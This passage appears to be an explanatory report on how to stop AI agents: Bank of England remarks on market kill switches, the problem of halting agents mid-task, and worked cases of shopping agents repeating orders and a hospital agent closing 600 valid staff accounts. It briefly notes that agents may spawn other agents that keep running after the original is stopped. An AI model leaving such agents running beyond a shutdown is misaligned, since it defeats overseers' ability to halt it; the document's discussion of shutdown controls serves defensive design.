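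### The Bank of England's remarks on kill switches

In her speech, Sarah Breeden also considered what might happen if many trading agents responded to the same event in the same way. The Bank of England is working with Germany's central bank and the BIS Innovation Hub, an international research centre for central banks, on simulations to test which design choices make agents herd.

Breeden said this work could explore whether markets need a way to restrict or halt all trading when flawed AI models set off a collapse. She compared such a safeguard to a circuit breaker or a kill switch, but did not propose a rule.

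A kill switch normally stops one firm's orders, while a circuit breaker pauses trading for everyone. The five-second pause during the Flash Crash was a circuit breaker, and it worked without anyone knowing which program was at fault. It would work just as well if the orders came from AI agents.

Other agents don't operate in a shared market that can be paused. If 300 providers of shopping agents used the same faulty model, its supplier could switch it off for all of them, but that might interrupt useful work for millions of people. Returning to the previous version would usually be better, if the supplier had kept it available.

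### Why stopping an agent is harder than cancelling orders

A kill function in trading can cancel only unfilled orders. Knight still had billions of dollars of unwanted shares after its router stopped. A trader can usually sell such shares, even at a loss, but nobody can undo the disclosure once a recipient has read a confidential e-mail.

An agent may also be in the middle of a task when it is shut down. Suppose the hospital's agent is moving patient records to a new server. If staff stop it after it has switched off the old server but before the new one is working, doctors may have no records. An agent with permissions like these needs a plan for stopping at each stage, which might mean finishing the current step, reversing it or handing the task to a person.

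Chan and colleagues point out that an agent may have created other agents, and that there was no reliable way to tell when this had happened. Stopping the original may leave the others running. They also warn that people may hesitate to stop an agent if other systems depend on it.

The Estonian Information System Authority's *Reason Reserve / Aruait* project, which is preparing public services for AI agents, includes permissions that users can withdraw to prevent further actions. Withdrawing permissions doesn't undo what an agent has already done, so a shutdown plan should also include a list of recent actions and instructions for reversing them where possible.

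### Case A: repeated purchases

Suppose the provider's shopping agents normally place ten $30 orders a minute at one shop. After an update, the agents stop recognising the shop's order confirmations. Each agent treats its order as failed and repeats it every minute, while ten more users start shopping there each minute.

The shop should receive 300 orders in half an hour. The table shows how many it would accept with different controls, assuming each user has a weekly limit of $150 and has not yet spent anything.

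| Control | Orders accepted in 30 minutes |
|---|---|
| None | 4,650 |
| The payment system enforces the weekly limit | 1,400 |
| The shop suspends the provider's agents after 30 orders in one minute | 90 |

The shop acts first, when its limit is reached in the fourth minute. By then, about 50 of the 90 orders are duplicates. The suspension also blocks about 260 legitimate orders over the rest of the half hour, but the affected users can shop for themselves, and unwanted parcels would be more trouble.

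The shop can do this only because the agents carry the provider's identifier. If the agents used ordinary browsers, the shop would see many customers placing repeat orders but could not tell that the orders came from one provider's agents. The payment system would then be the main safeguard until the provider noticed the fault.

Once the shop alerts it, the provider uses its kill function to stop purchases everywhere, in case other shops have the same problem. It then restores the old version and asks the shop to cancel any duplicate orders that have not shipped. The FTC plays no part in the shutdown, but it can later use the logs to check whether the provider had tested the update.

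### Case B: closed accounts

Suppose the hospital asks its agent at 2 a.m. to close the accounts of staff who have left, but the list of those staff includes 600 doctors and nurses who still work there. The agent starts a script that closes one account a second.

No shop or payment network is involved. The model supplier may see the command, but it looks like routine work, and the supplier does not know the list is wrong. Even if the supplier cut off the model, the script would keep running on the hospital's own computers.

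The hospital's account system is the most important place to enforce a limit. If it requires a person's approval to close more than 20 accounts in an hour, it stops the script after 20 seconds. Without that limit, a nurse might report a failed login after four minutes, by which time 240 people would have lost access.

Staff then have to stop the script, disable the agent's account and look for any other accounts it has created. They also have to reopen the 240 accounts, starting with those of people on duty. This requires a few emergency accounts that the agent cannot change, because it might have locked out the administrators too.

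The authority could not have acted within four minutes, but it could use the register afterwards to warn other hospitals whose agents have the same permissions.
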